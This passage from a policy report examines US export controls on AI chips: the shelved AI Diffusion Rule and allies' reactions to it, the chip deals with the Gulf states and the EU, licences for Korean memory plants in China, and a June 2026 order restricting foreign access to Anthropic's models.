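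As a side effect of the exemption, a developer in Lisbon could avoid the American licence requirement by publishing the weights. CSIS warned that countries outside the favoured group would turn to open models for this reason, and that China, which publishes the most of them, would gain. Foreign customers could still use American models over a network, and BIS promised not to restrict this for approved data centres abroad unless it placed equivalent limits on computing in the United States. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models later restricted this kind of access.

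### Allies outside the favoured group

Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were outside the favoured group, including Poland, the three Baltic states, and founding members Portugal and Luxembourg. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 of 27 EU members that were also outside it. Neutral Switzerland and Israel, a close security partner, were left out too. Little in existing American policy suggested these exclusions, since Poland, Portugal and Switzerland all belonged to A:5, the BIS country group for close partners.

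BIS listed the 18 names in the regulation but set no criteria by which another country could join them. CSIS inferred that Washington had unofficially selected partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own, and that it saw some otherwise reliable allies as places from which chips might leak. Neutrality alone cannot explain Switzerland's exclusion, since Ireland, which is also militarily neutral, was on the list.

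The European Commission responded the same day. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič said they had already raised their concerns with the outgoing administration and looked forward to talking to the next one.

Poland reacted more angrily. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision incomprehensible and said it showed that Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally". The ministry said nobody had consulted it, according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) by PAP, the state news agency. The Polish embassy asked Washington to explain the classification, and the US agreed to hold consultations.

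The Baltic foreign ministers worried mainly about the EU's single market. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions" in it, and members of the European Parliament raised the same objection. The single market is supposed to let goods move freely between member states, but under the buyer's certificate a German company would have had to promise an American agency not to resell its chips to a Polish company without permission.

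In Lisbon, China was the suspected reason for Portugal's exclusion. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases* cited Chinese state stakes in Portugal's electricity companies, its largest insurer and a major bank, and the country's historical ties with Macau. American officials did not confirm this. Portugal was left out even though it had in effect banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2023, going further than most EU members. When the newspaper asked the US embassy for an explanation in March, the embassy said it had nothing to share and encouraged people to submit comments.

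The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, was also unsure of the reason and wondered whether it was security or a wish to slow Swiss development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports that by April his government had hired the law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access.

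### How much the quotas would have hurt

The quota would have had little short-term effect on most of these countries. Portugal's national supercomputer had about 130 graphics processors, and ECO News found no Portuguese buyer that came close to the quota. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, also predicted no noticeable short-term effect on Poland, but said the limits could hold back advanced models there later. Switzerland was closer to the limit. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each with an H100-class processor, and a second machine that size would have used about a fifth of the quota.

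The serious risk was to large projects that did not exist yet. The EU planned to fund up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with as many as 100,000 advanced chips, and Portugal hoped to host one. That many GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, would total 6 billion TPP, more than seven times the country quota and more than even a nationally approved operator could hold in 2027. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* noted that Spain, France and Italy, Portugal's likely rivals for the funding, had no such limit.

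The uncertainty was itself harmful. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, told Swissinfo that his colleagues were already working out their chip needs for the next five years, which was "impossible to plan if you don't even know if your orders will be realised". EPFL was in the same position as the company in the worked example. Rui Oliveira, who directs a Portuguese computing centre, was more concerned about reputation. He expected investors to see Portugal in a different colour from its neighbours on a map and ask what was wrong with the country.

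### The authors' reasons and the critics'

The Biden administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the training of the most powerful models in the United States and closely allied countries. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, stated both aims in BIS's announcement. Officials feared that advanced models would help people build chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance.

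Quotas are used because an agency short of inspectors can enforce a cap on a country's total chip imports more easily than it can check thousands of end users. A cap also limits how many chips are available to smuggle, although a smuggler needs only a small part of a 50,000-chip quota.

BIS also defended the rule as predictable. The preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites the 2018 export control statute, which requires rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to adapt. BIS wrote in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that a three-year roadmap was meant to "give predictability to industry". The agency declined to set quotas beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs and in the industry, and planned a public dashboard showing how much of each quota remained.

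The claim was fair for some buyers. Companies in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip. The rule made licensing more predictable for them, and CSIS counted them among the possible winners because they would be able to place small orders without a licence and would have presumed approval up to a published limit. Buyers in Poland and Switzerland had needed no licence, so the rule introduced a licensing requirement for them.

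Turkel criticized the rule in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, written for the conservative Hudson Institute, arguing that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, called the division of the world into blocs "Cold War thinking". CSIS accepted much of the security case but doubted that excluded countries would tolerate permanent dependence. It expected them to seek promotion to the top group first and thought that, if this failed, they might jointly build a less advanced but independent set of AI chips, models and services, a "Third Way" between the United States and China.

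In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asks whether export controls can create a US-led global AI ecosystem. The four months before the rule was shelved give only a partial answer. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and the Baltic states all asked Washington for better terms, as CSIS had predicted, but it is much less certain that they would have kept asking after two or three refusals.

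### Shelved but still on the books

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In a statement quoted by The Portugal News (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", a complaint the allies had also made. BIS named no replacement. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, there were signs that the administration preferred to negotiate country by country, as it was then doing in the Gulf.

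Alongside the announcement, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US law, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology without a licence. Excluded allies were regaining access to American chips while being told not to buy the main Chinese alternative.

The withdrawal then stalled. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed the project as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", according to the rule's entry in the official record kept for BIS (2025), but the text formally stayed in force. The way BIS had drafted it caused trouble. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, and in January 2025 BIS folded this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide one. An exporter who thought the worldwide requirement was suspended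 could conclude that selling those chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia no longer required a licence.

Careful lawyers disagreed. The Mondaq analysis warned in May 2025 that the older controls still applied, including the one on Chinese-owned companies abroad. But enough exporters were confused that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. National Law Review reported that the agency said the 2023 requirement had never lapsed and pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice". This was another informal assurance, with no end date and no published criteria for who counted as genuine.

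BIS removed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the regulation that brought in new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that this ended the worldwide licence requirement, the code for model weights, the exemptions for favoured countries and small orders, and the approval scheme for data centres. Ending the data centre scheme closed a route to approval that BIS had first opened in October 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule and its quotas.

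### The six questions

The rule gave companies four months to prepare and a year to meet its main security requirements. BIS said the delay was meant to give them predictability. Allied governments got less notice. The European Commission knew enough to object before publication, but Poland's digital ministry said it had heard nothing, and the country list surprised the Portuguese government. Two days before companies had to comply, after they had spent four months preparing, BIS announced that it would cancel the rule.

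The AI Diffusion Rule set out the exact quota, small-order limit and security conditions for a buyer in Prague, but no criteria for the Czech government to join the favoured group. BIS had written a test for country eligibility four months earlier, for the Implemented Export Controls exception.

Nobody can measure how quickly BIS would have decided applications under the rule, because the agency never ran the system. It aimed to decide applications for universal authorisation within 30 days. But the rule would have cut the normal life of a licence for these chips from four years to one, and BIS would generally have limited each licence to the quantity on a purchase order, so a company building in stages over three years would have had to keep applying.

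**Reasons.** BIS explained at length why it wanted quotas. It gave Portugal and Switzerland no public explanation of why they were under them.

The rule gave existing contracts little protection. Chips already on their way to a foreign buyer on 15 May 2025 could proceed under the old terms if they arrived by 16 June. Orders that the seller had accepted but not yet shipped had no such protection, even if the buyer had already paid for a building to house the chips.

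BIS reversed the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, before any buyer had lost a shipment because of it. Formal withdrawal took another 18 months, and during that time a press release was the only basis for the restored access of Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

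## Chip licences settled by political agreement: the Gulf states and the European Union

BIS dropped the country quotas in May 2025. That same month, President Trump toured the Gulf, and his administration announced agreements to sell AI technology to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In August the United States and the European Union issued a looser joint statement on chips. In each case political leaders settled access first, and BIS dealt with licences afterwards if buyers needed them.

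The UAE and Saudi Arabia are US security partners without a defence treaty, although Washington named the UAE a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024. Twenty-three of the 27 EU members are US treaty allies through NATO. The Gulf states nevertheless got much more specific terms than the EU.

### From promise to licence in the Gulf

- May 2025: Nvidia announced that it would ship 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. American chip companies promised the two countries hundreds of thousands of chips in all, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. The United States and the UAE also agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI.
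- Early October 2025: Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had issued the first licences under the UAE agreement. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE.
- 19 November 2025: The Commerce Department approved sales to Humain and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.
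- 10 July 2026: BIS moved the UAE into A:5, its country group for close partners, and listed the buyers there that could now receive AI chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia got no such list.
- 19 November 2026: BIS wrote a licence requirement for the UAE into the regulations, with an exception for the listed buyers.

Despite presidential backing, G42 and Humain waited about six months from the May announcements for their licences, roughly three times the 62 days BIS took on an average application in 2025. The comparison is rough because BIS counts from the day it registers an application, and the two companies may have applied well after the announcements.

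At about 60,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country over three years. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. At that price, the "several billion dollars" of October licences would have covered more than 100,000 chips, so American companies were probably licensed for more chips in the UAE than G42 was.

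### What the Gulf states gave in return

The UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to match in America whatever the company builds at home, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). These investments do not stop chips from reaching China, but G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain also made promises about Chinese suppliers. Humain publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. G42 had promised to divest from Huawei before a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in 2024, as Bloomberg reported in NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, so the 2025 agreement may have reinforced that promise but did not produce it.

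The Commerce Department made the November 2025 licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The people who described the agreements to Bloomberg declined to give the specific terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own approvals. G42 said a compliance system that it had developed and American officials had approved would govern its chips. Both companies wanted the licences, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the conditions. Some security officials in the Trump administration remained worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing.

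### The UAE clause of November 2026

Before July 2026, buyers in the UAE needed a licence for AI chips because BIS had placed the country in D:4, a group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) called this a mixed signal, since BIS formally treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. Moving a country from D:4 to A:5 would normally end the licence requirement. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted the buyers it named in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

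| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Exemption expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
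| Everyone else | Yes | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The same condition applies to transfers inside the country, so G42 could not resell its chips to an unlisted Dubai bank without a licence. G42's published entry sets no maximum number of chips, whereas its November 2025 licence had a limit of 35,000.

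In its July rule, BIS wrote the UAE into the text of the regulations for somewhat less powerful AI chips. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which was still in the regulations, and said in the preamble that it would keep enforcing that requirement in the UAE. Baker McKenzie pointed out this difference. When BIS deleted the worldwide requirement in November, it would have removed the legal basis for licensing the most powerful chips in the UAE.

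The November clause requires a licence for the UAE except in transactions that involve only pre-approved entities. Holland & Knight count this as a new requirement, but for most Emirati buyers it put into the regulations what BIS was already enforcing.

The UAE exemption is narrower than the one BIS gave Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries on the same day. In those countries, companies with American headquarters generally need no licence if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the UAE, only the listed American companies are exempt. An unlisted Texas start-up therefore needs a licence to install chips in Abu Dhabi but can usually install the same chips in Singapore without one.

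### The European Union's $40 billion

Trump and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed a trade deal on 27 July 2025 and published a joint statement on 21 August. In the European Commission's text, *Joint Statement United States-European Union Framework Agreement* (2025), the EU "intends" to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also "plans" to work with Washington to align its technology security rules with American ones, so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States promised to "endeavour to facilitate" exports once those requirements were in place. EUbusiness criticised this wording for making Europe's access depend on American goodwill.

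None of this was legally binding. Governments use "intends", "plans" and "endeavour" when they want to avoid an obligation, and the Commission calls the July deal a "political agreement" on its page *EU-US trade deal*. Some summaries nevertheless described the intention as a commitment, including *Trade Explainer August 2025 US-EU Joint Statement* (2025) from GMF, a transatlantic think tank. *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, found both the purchase figure and the security commitments provisional.

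The $40 billion figure was also very high. At the price reported in the Gulf case, $1 billion for 35,000 chips, it would buy about 1.4 million GB300s. Filling all five of the EU's planned AI gigafactories at that price would cost about $14 billion. Private companies would have had to buy most of the rest, and the Commission cannot order them to.

Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) read the US-EU statement as suggesting that the United States would not export the chips until the EU improved its safeguards. On that reading, European buyers would have been worse off, because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule three months earlier and most European companies could already buy chips without a licence. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the deal would give Europe a "steady supply", but American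 policy already allowed one. The statement could at most have reassured Europeans that Washington would not bring the restrictions back.

It is hard to say how much of the $40 billion Europeans have since spent, because the statement sets no deadline and does not define which purchases count. In November 2026 BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, giving a firmer legal basis to 17 EU members' access, which had rested on a press release. But BIS described this as completing the withdrawal it had announced in May 2025, two months before the trade deal, so there is little reason to credit the deal for the change.

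BIS's November rule requires a licence for AI chips going to data centres anywhere, including Europe, that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The EU had planned to write such safeguards with the United States, but BIS imposed this one itself without waiting for European law on security.

### The six questions

| Question | Gulf states | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The July 2026 rule took effect on the day BIS made it public. It loosened controls, so this hurt nobody. | The joint statement changed no licence terms. |
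| Criteria | BIS weighs US national security and foreign policy, and the buyer's compliance capabilities and record. It sets no pass mark. | The EU was to meet "requirements" that the two sides had not yet specified. |
| Time | About six months for the first direct licences. Since July 2026, officials have had 30 days to decide who joins the UAE list. | Most buyers needed no licence. |
| Reasons | BIS explained why it raised the UAE's status, but not why it chose G42 over other Emirati companies. | The statement gave only the aim of preventing leakage. |
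| Existing contracts | The July rule has no protection for orders still undelivered when an approval expires. | The statement has no clause on contracts. |
| Reversal | BIS has not reversed the approvals. G42's exemption has an end date. | Neither side has a binding promise to reverse. |

The Secretary of Commerce rules on each request to join the UAE list, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review applications in the usual licensing process, have no stated role. This arrangement should make decisions quicker, but it gives the White House more influence over the outcome.

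### Certainty for a few

The November 2026 tightening of licensing rules did not affect listed buyers in the UAE. Singapore had three days' notice of its new licence requirement, while that same week Amazon and Microsoft could still ship chips to their Abu Dhabi data centres without a licence. A negotiated place on a published list protected them better than general good standing protected buyers in Singapore. The list is also more reliable than a minister's spoken assurance because suppliers and banks can check it.

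There are very few such buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* noted that BIS had approved only two commercial Emirati firms. BIS expected the July rule, which also eased exports of military and energy equipment, to save about 50 of the roughly 30,500 licence applications it handles each year. Other Emirati companies can apply for a licence or a place on the list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advised companies in the UAE to consider applying. But a private hospital in Dubai cannot tell from the published criteria whether it would succeed, so it faces the same uncertainty that leads the company in the worked example to put off building.

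The deals also depend on the current leadership in Washington. Earlier officials were reluctant to allow direct sales to state-backed Gulf companies, but the Trump administration approved them within a year of taking office. Its successor could reverse that policy as quickly. The 2018 export control statute exempts BIS from advance notice and public comment requirements, so BIS could remove a company from the list in a rule that takes effect the same day.

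The UAE was also promoted for political reasons. In the Federal Register notice, BIS praised the country's export controls but also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. A company can improve its compliance system, but it cannot give Washington military support or settle a dispute between two presidents.

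G42's deadline will show how far Washington uses this power. The company is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI, inside a planned five-gigawatt campus. By 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to keep their exemption. BIS did not define the term in the rule, and it is unclear how a firm chaired by a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family would meet it. The requirement falls due after G42 has invested in the site, when a licensing government has the most leverage. It could also be a safeguard, since US courts and inspectors could reach an American company more easily.

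Humain's position is weaker because its 35,000 chips are covered by an ordinary licence, which BIS can revoke without notice, and Saudi Arabia has no list to which Humain could be added.

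## Standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, and its withdrawal

Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, use American machines in their big factories in China. In October 2023 the United States gave those factories open-ended permission to keep buying such machines. In August 2025 it announced that the permission would end at the close of the year, and the companies now depend on one-year licences. The rules for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plant in Nanjing changed in much the same way. Taiwan is a close security partner of the United States but, unlike South Korea, has no defence treaty with it.

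### Why a Korean factory needs American permission

AI data centres need a lot of both main kinds of memory chip. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, for instance in solid-state drives. Koh (2026), an economist at the regional research body AMRO, reports that contract prices for DRAM rose 170% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 because AI demand had exceeded supply.

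Samsung and SK Hynix together hold about 70% of the DRAM market and 54% of the NAND market, according to Business Recorder, which also cites analysts' estimates that SK Hynix makes 30% to 40% of its memory in China. Samsung makes only NAND there, at a plant in Xi'an that produces about 40% of the company's NAND worldwide. SK Hynix makes DRAM at a plant in Wuxi that produced about 13% of the world's supply in 2022, according to an estimate Gao cites. It also makes NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel and now runs through its American subsidiary, Solidigm.

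The October 2022 controls covered chipmaking machines as well as AI chips. They required a licence to supply any plant in China that made chips beyond set thresholds, such as NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned plants and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals, according to the agency's summary in Converge Digest. BIS (2023) explained that the controls included memory because advanced weapons need fast, high-volume data storage. The Dalian plant uses tools from the American companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. A chip plant that can't replace its machines can keep running at first, but it falls behind its rivals.

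### From a one-year letter to no end date

BIS wrote to SK Hynix within a week of the October 2022 rule, allowing the company and its suppliers to maintain current production in China for one year without further licences, according to the company's announcement in TechPowerUp, *SK hynix to Maintain Current Production at Global Fabs* (2022). Samsung and TSMC also received one-year permissions. These were informal arrangements, made within days to solve an urgent problem. In June 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told industry officials that the permissions would be extended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Extends Waiver on Semiconductor Export Controls to China*.

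On 9 October 2023, two days before the letters were due to expire, South Korea's presidential office announced that the two companies could supply their Chinese plants "without a separate license process or time limit", The Korea Times (2023) reported. BIS allowed this by expanding the validated end-user status that the Wuxi plant had held since 2010 and the Xi'an plant since 2013. Under BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), suppliers could ship almost anything needed to make NAND in Xi'an and DRAM in Wuxi. The main exclusion was extreme ultraviolet equipment, the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Dalian plant had a separate entry, still in Intel's name. TSMC's Nanjing plant got formal status in May 2024, replacing its letters, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

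BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists the obligations that came with the status: civilian use only, American approval of the plants' customers, protection of the technology, and regular reporting.

Seoul treated the status as lasting. Choi Sang-mok, a senior presidential secretary, said the companies could now "calmly seek long-term global management strategies", according to Reuters' *S Korean firms get indefinite waiver on US chip gear supplies* (2023). BIS called the status evidence of a close partnership but never said how long it would last, and the rule contained neither an end date nor a guarantee. TSMC warned investors in its annual report that Washington could revoke its exemption at any time, according to heise online's *Fab in China*. Analysts quoted by KED Global (2023) expected the Korean companies to cut production in China even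 with the waiver.

### The notice of August 2025

BIS announced the end of the status on 29 August 2025, less than 23 months after expanding it. Suppliers had until 31 December, 120 days after the notice's formal publication, to apply for licences. The notice covered Xi'an, Wuxi and the Dalian plant, which was listed under Intel's name. It did not cover TSMC's Nanjing plant, but that plant also lost its status on 31 December, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

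BIS said it withdrew the status out of fairness to American companies. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called it a "Biden-era loophole" that no American-owned plant had. That was true in August 2025, but only because Intel had sold its Dalian plant. Intel had once held validated status in China, though not necessarily on the broad terms of 2023. BIS accused neither Korean company of breaking its conditions.

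BIS also announced that it intended to approve new applications for licences to operate the existing plants, but not applications to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

In its formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year, an increase of about 3% over its 2025 total. It estimated that filling in the extra forms would take 495 hours, or just under half an hour each, not including the wait for an answer.

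SK Hynix shares fell 4.8% and Samsung's 3% on 1 September, the first trading day after the announcement (Aimuengheuwa, 2025). The benchmark index in Seoul was down only 0.7% that morning, so investors were reacting mainly to news about the two companies. SK Hynix's larger fall fits its heavier reliance on China. One analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post (2025) thought the change could help the American memory maker Micron because it depends less on Chinese plants.

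South Korea's industry ministry responded mildly. It promised to coordinate closely with Washington and discuss ways to lighten the burden on South Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Direct Impact on Samsung and SK Hynix's Chinese Plants*. SK Hynix said it would stay in touch with both governments, and Samsung declined to comment.

### One year at a time

News of the replacement came on 30 December, a day before the old status lapsed. *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (Reuters, 2025) reported that the United States had given both companies a licence for 2026. TSMC told Jin and Lee (2025) that it also got one for its Nanjing plant, which let all its suppliers ship without separate licences. If the Korean companies' licences work the same way, their plants have needed far fewer than 1,000 applications a year.

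The new licences are narrower than the old status. The Dalian licence limits how much equipment SK Hynix may bring in, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

Samsung and SK Hynix both raised equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants in the year after September 2025, when analysts had expected them to move production home over time. Their plans run through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* said Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286, and aims to make 40,000 wafers of them a month by December 2027. They said SK Hynix wants to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more.

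Going from 192 layers to 240 looks like the kind of upgrade that BIS had said it would not license. One source told Reuters that SK Hynix has permission for up to 240 layers at Dalian. Samsung said its work follows American rules and adds no capacity. Reuters could not establish how many licences Washington had granted for the upgrades, and BIS referred it to the 2025 statement. Either the companies are using equipment that needs no American licence, or BIS is privately approving some upgrades that its published policy rules out. If BIS is approving them privately, the published policy would be a poor guide for the next applicant.

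Waiting is the riskier choice for Samsung and SK Hynix because they have permission now and may not have it next year. The company in the worked example could respond to uncertainty by waiting because it expected an answer later. High prices and competition also favor the extra spending. NAND cost about seven times as much in October 2026 as in mid-2023. China's YMTC took 38.5% of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% in 2025, while both Korean companies lost share.

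### Nothing settled for 2027

Neither BIS nor the companies had announced licences for 2027 by early December 2026. In early November SK Hynix was still negotiating one just to maintain its Dalian plant, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

A second request is harder to judge. SK Hynix wants to install American machines in a production hall at its Dalian site, which was built in 2023 and left mostly empty when memory prices slumped. The revenue would help pay for two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, costing about $45 billion. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the company argues it would only be equipping a room it already has, while Washington sees a possible expansion. Both positions are arguable because BIS did not define "expand capacity" when it announced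 the policy.

Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. Kessler, the head of BIS, still refused to allow upgrades or expansion, though the department had not formally denied the licence. Solidigm says it has not decided where to build.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*, the South Korean government was working behind the scenes on the shipments and watching a bill in Congress that would tighten limits on what allies, including South Korea, may sell to Chinese chip plants.

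### The six questions

| Question | Open-ended status, 2023 to 2025 | Yearly licences, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | BIS gave 120 days' warning that the status would end. | News of the 2026 licences came a day before the old status lapsed. |
| Criteria | BIS published the eligible goods and the plants' obligations. | BIS will license operation but not expansion or upgrades. It did not define those words, and the quantity limits are not public. |
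| Time | Suppliers needed no decision for each sale. | The first licences came within the 120 days. |
| Reasons | BIS cited fairness to American companies. | BIS has not publicly explained why the licences last only a year. |
| Existing contracts | The notice did not protect orders still undelivered on 31 December, but suppliers had four months to ship them. | Orders for the following year depend on renewal. |
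| Reversal | BIS withdrew the status 26 months after enlarging it. | BIS has not restored it. |

### Broken promise or orderly end

South Korean officials have good reason to feel let down. Washington enlarged the permission after consulting them, called it a sign of partnership, and then withdrew it without alleging any breach. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that American policy imposes heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs, and that Beijing is exploiting the resentment. China's state-run Global Times has already urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

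The American case is also reasonable. The companies got four months' notice, and their plants never lost access to equipment. The 2023 rule did not promise permanence, and the phrase "without time limit" came from Seoul. An unlimited exemption would have let memory production in China advance as fast as in South Korea, which would have conflicted with controls intended to slow China's progress in chips.

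The United States has the stronger case on the withdrawal itself. No ally can expect an exemption from another country's security rules to last forever, and 120 days is generous compared with the three days Singapore got in 2026. But fairness is only a reason to require licences for the plants, not to limit those licences to one year when an ordinary American export licence lasts four.

Licence length matters a great deal to a factory. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new machine needs five years of American spare parts and servicing to pay for itself, and that BIS renews a licence nine times out of ten. With yearly licences, the owner needs four renewals, and the chance of getting them all is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With a four-year licence, the owner needs only one, and the chance is 90%, provided BIS does not revoke the licence early.

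A yearly licence also means the companies must negotiate every autumn. That may be part of its appeal to American officials, who are pressing both companies to build plants in the United States. SK Hynix has used the talks to make its own demands, linking the New York plants to Dalian. If Kessler's refusal stands, it will keep American machines out of one Chinese production hall, and the United States may lose a $45 billion investment.

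## The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

Customers in every allied country lost access to Fable 5 at once because it ran on servers under Anthropic's control, whereas a chip already delivered to Warsaw or Seoul keeps working when the licence terms change.

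### From launch to recall in three days

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Only American organisations could join at first, which frustrated foreign diplomats, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. By June the group spanned more than 15 countries and included health care, power and water organisations, The Jerusalem Post reported.

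- 2 June: President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their strongest models for 30 days before release. Testing is voluntary, and lobbying reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
- Early June: After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos.
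- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse.
- 12 June: The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The EU lost the access it had just won.
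- 26 June: A second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. The partners were all American. Fable 5 stayed off.
- 30 June: The department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### When using a model counts as exporting it

The order was an "is-informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS had used the same kind of letter to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identified two legal grounds in the order. One is a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a clause of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military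 intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

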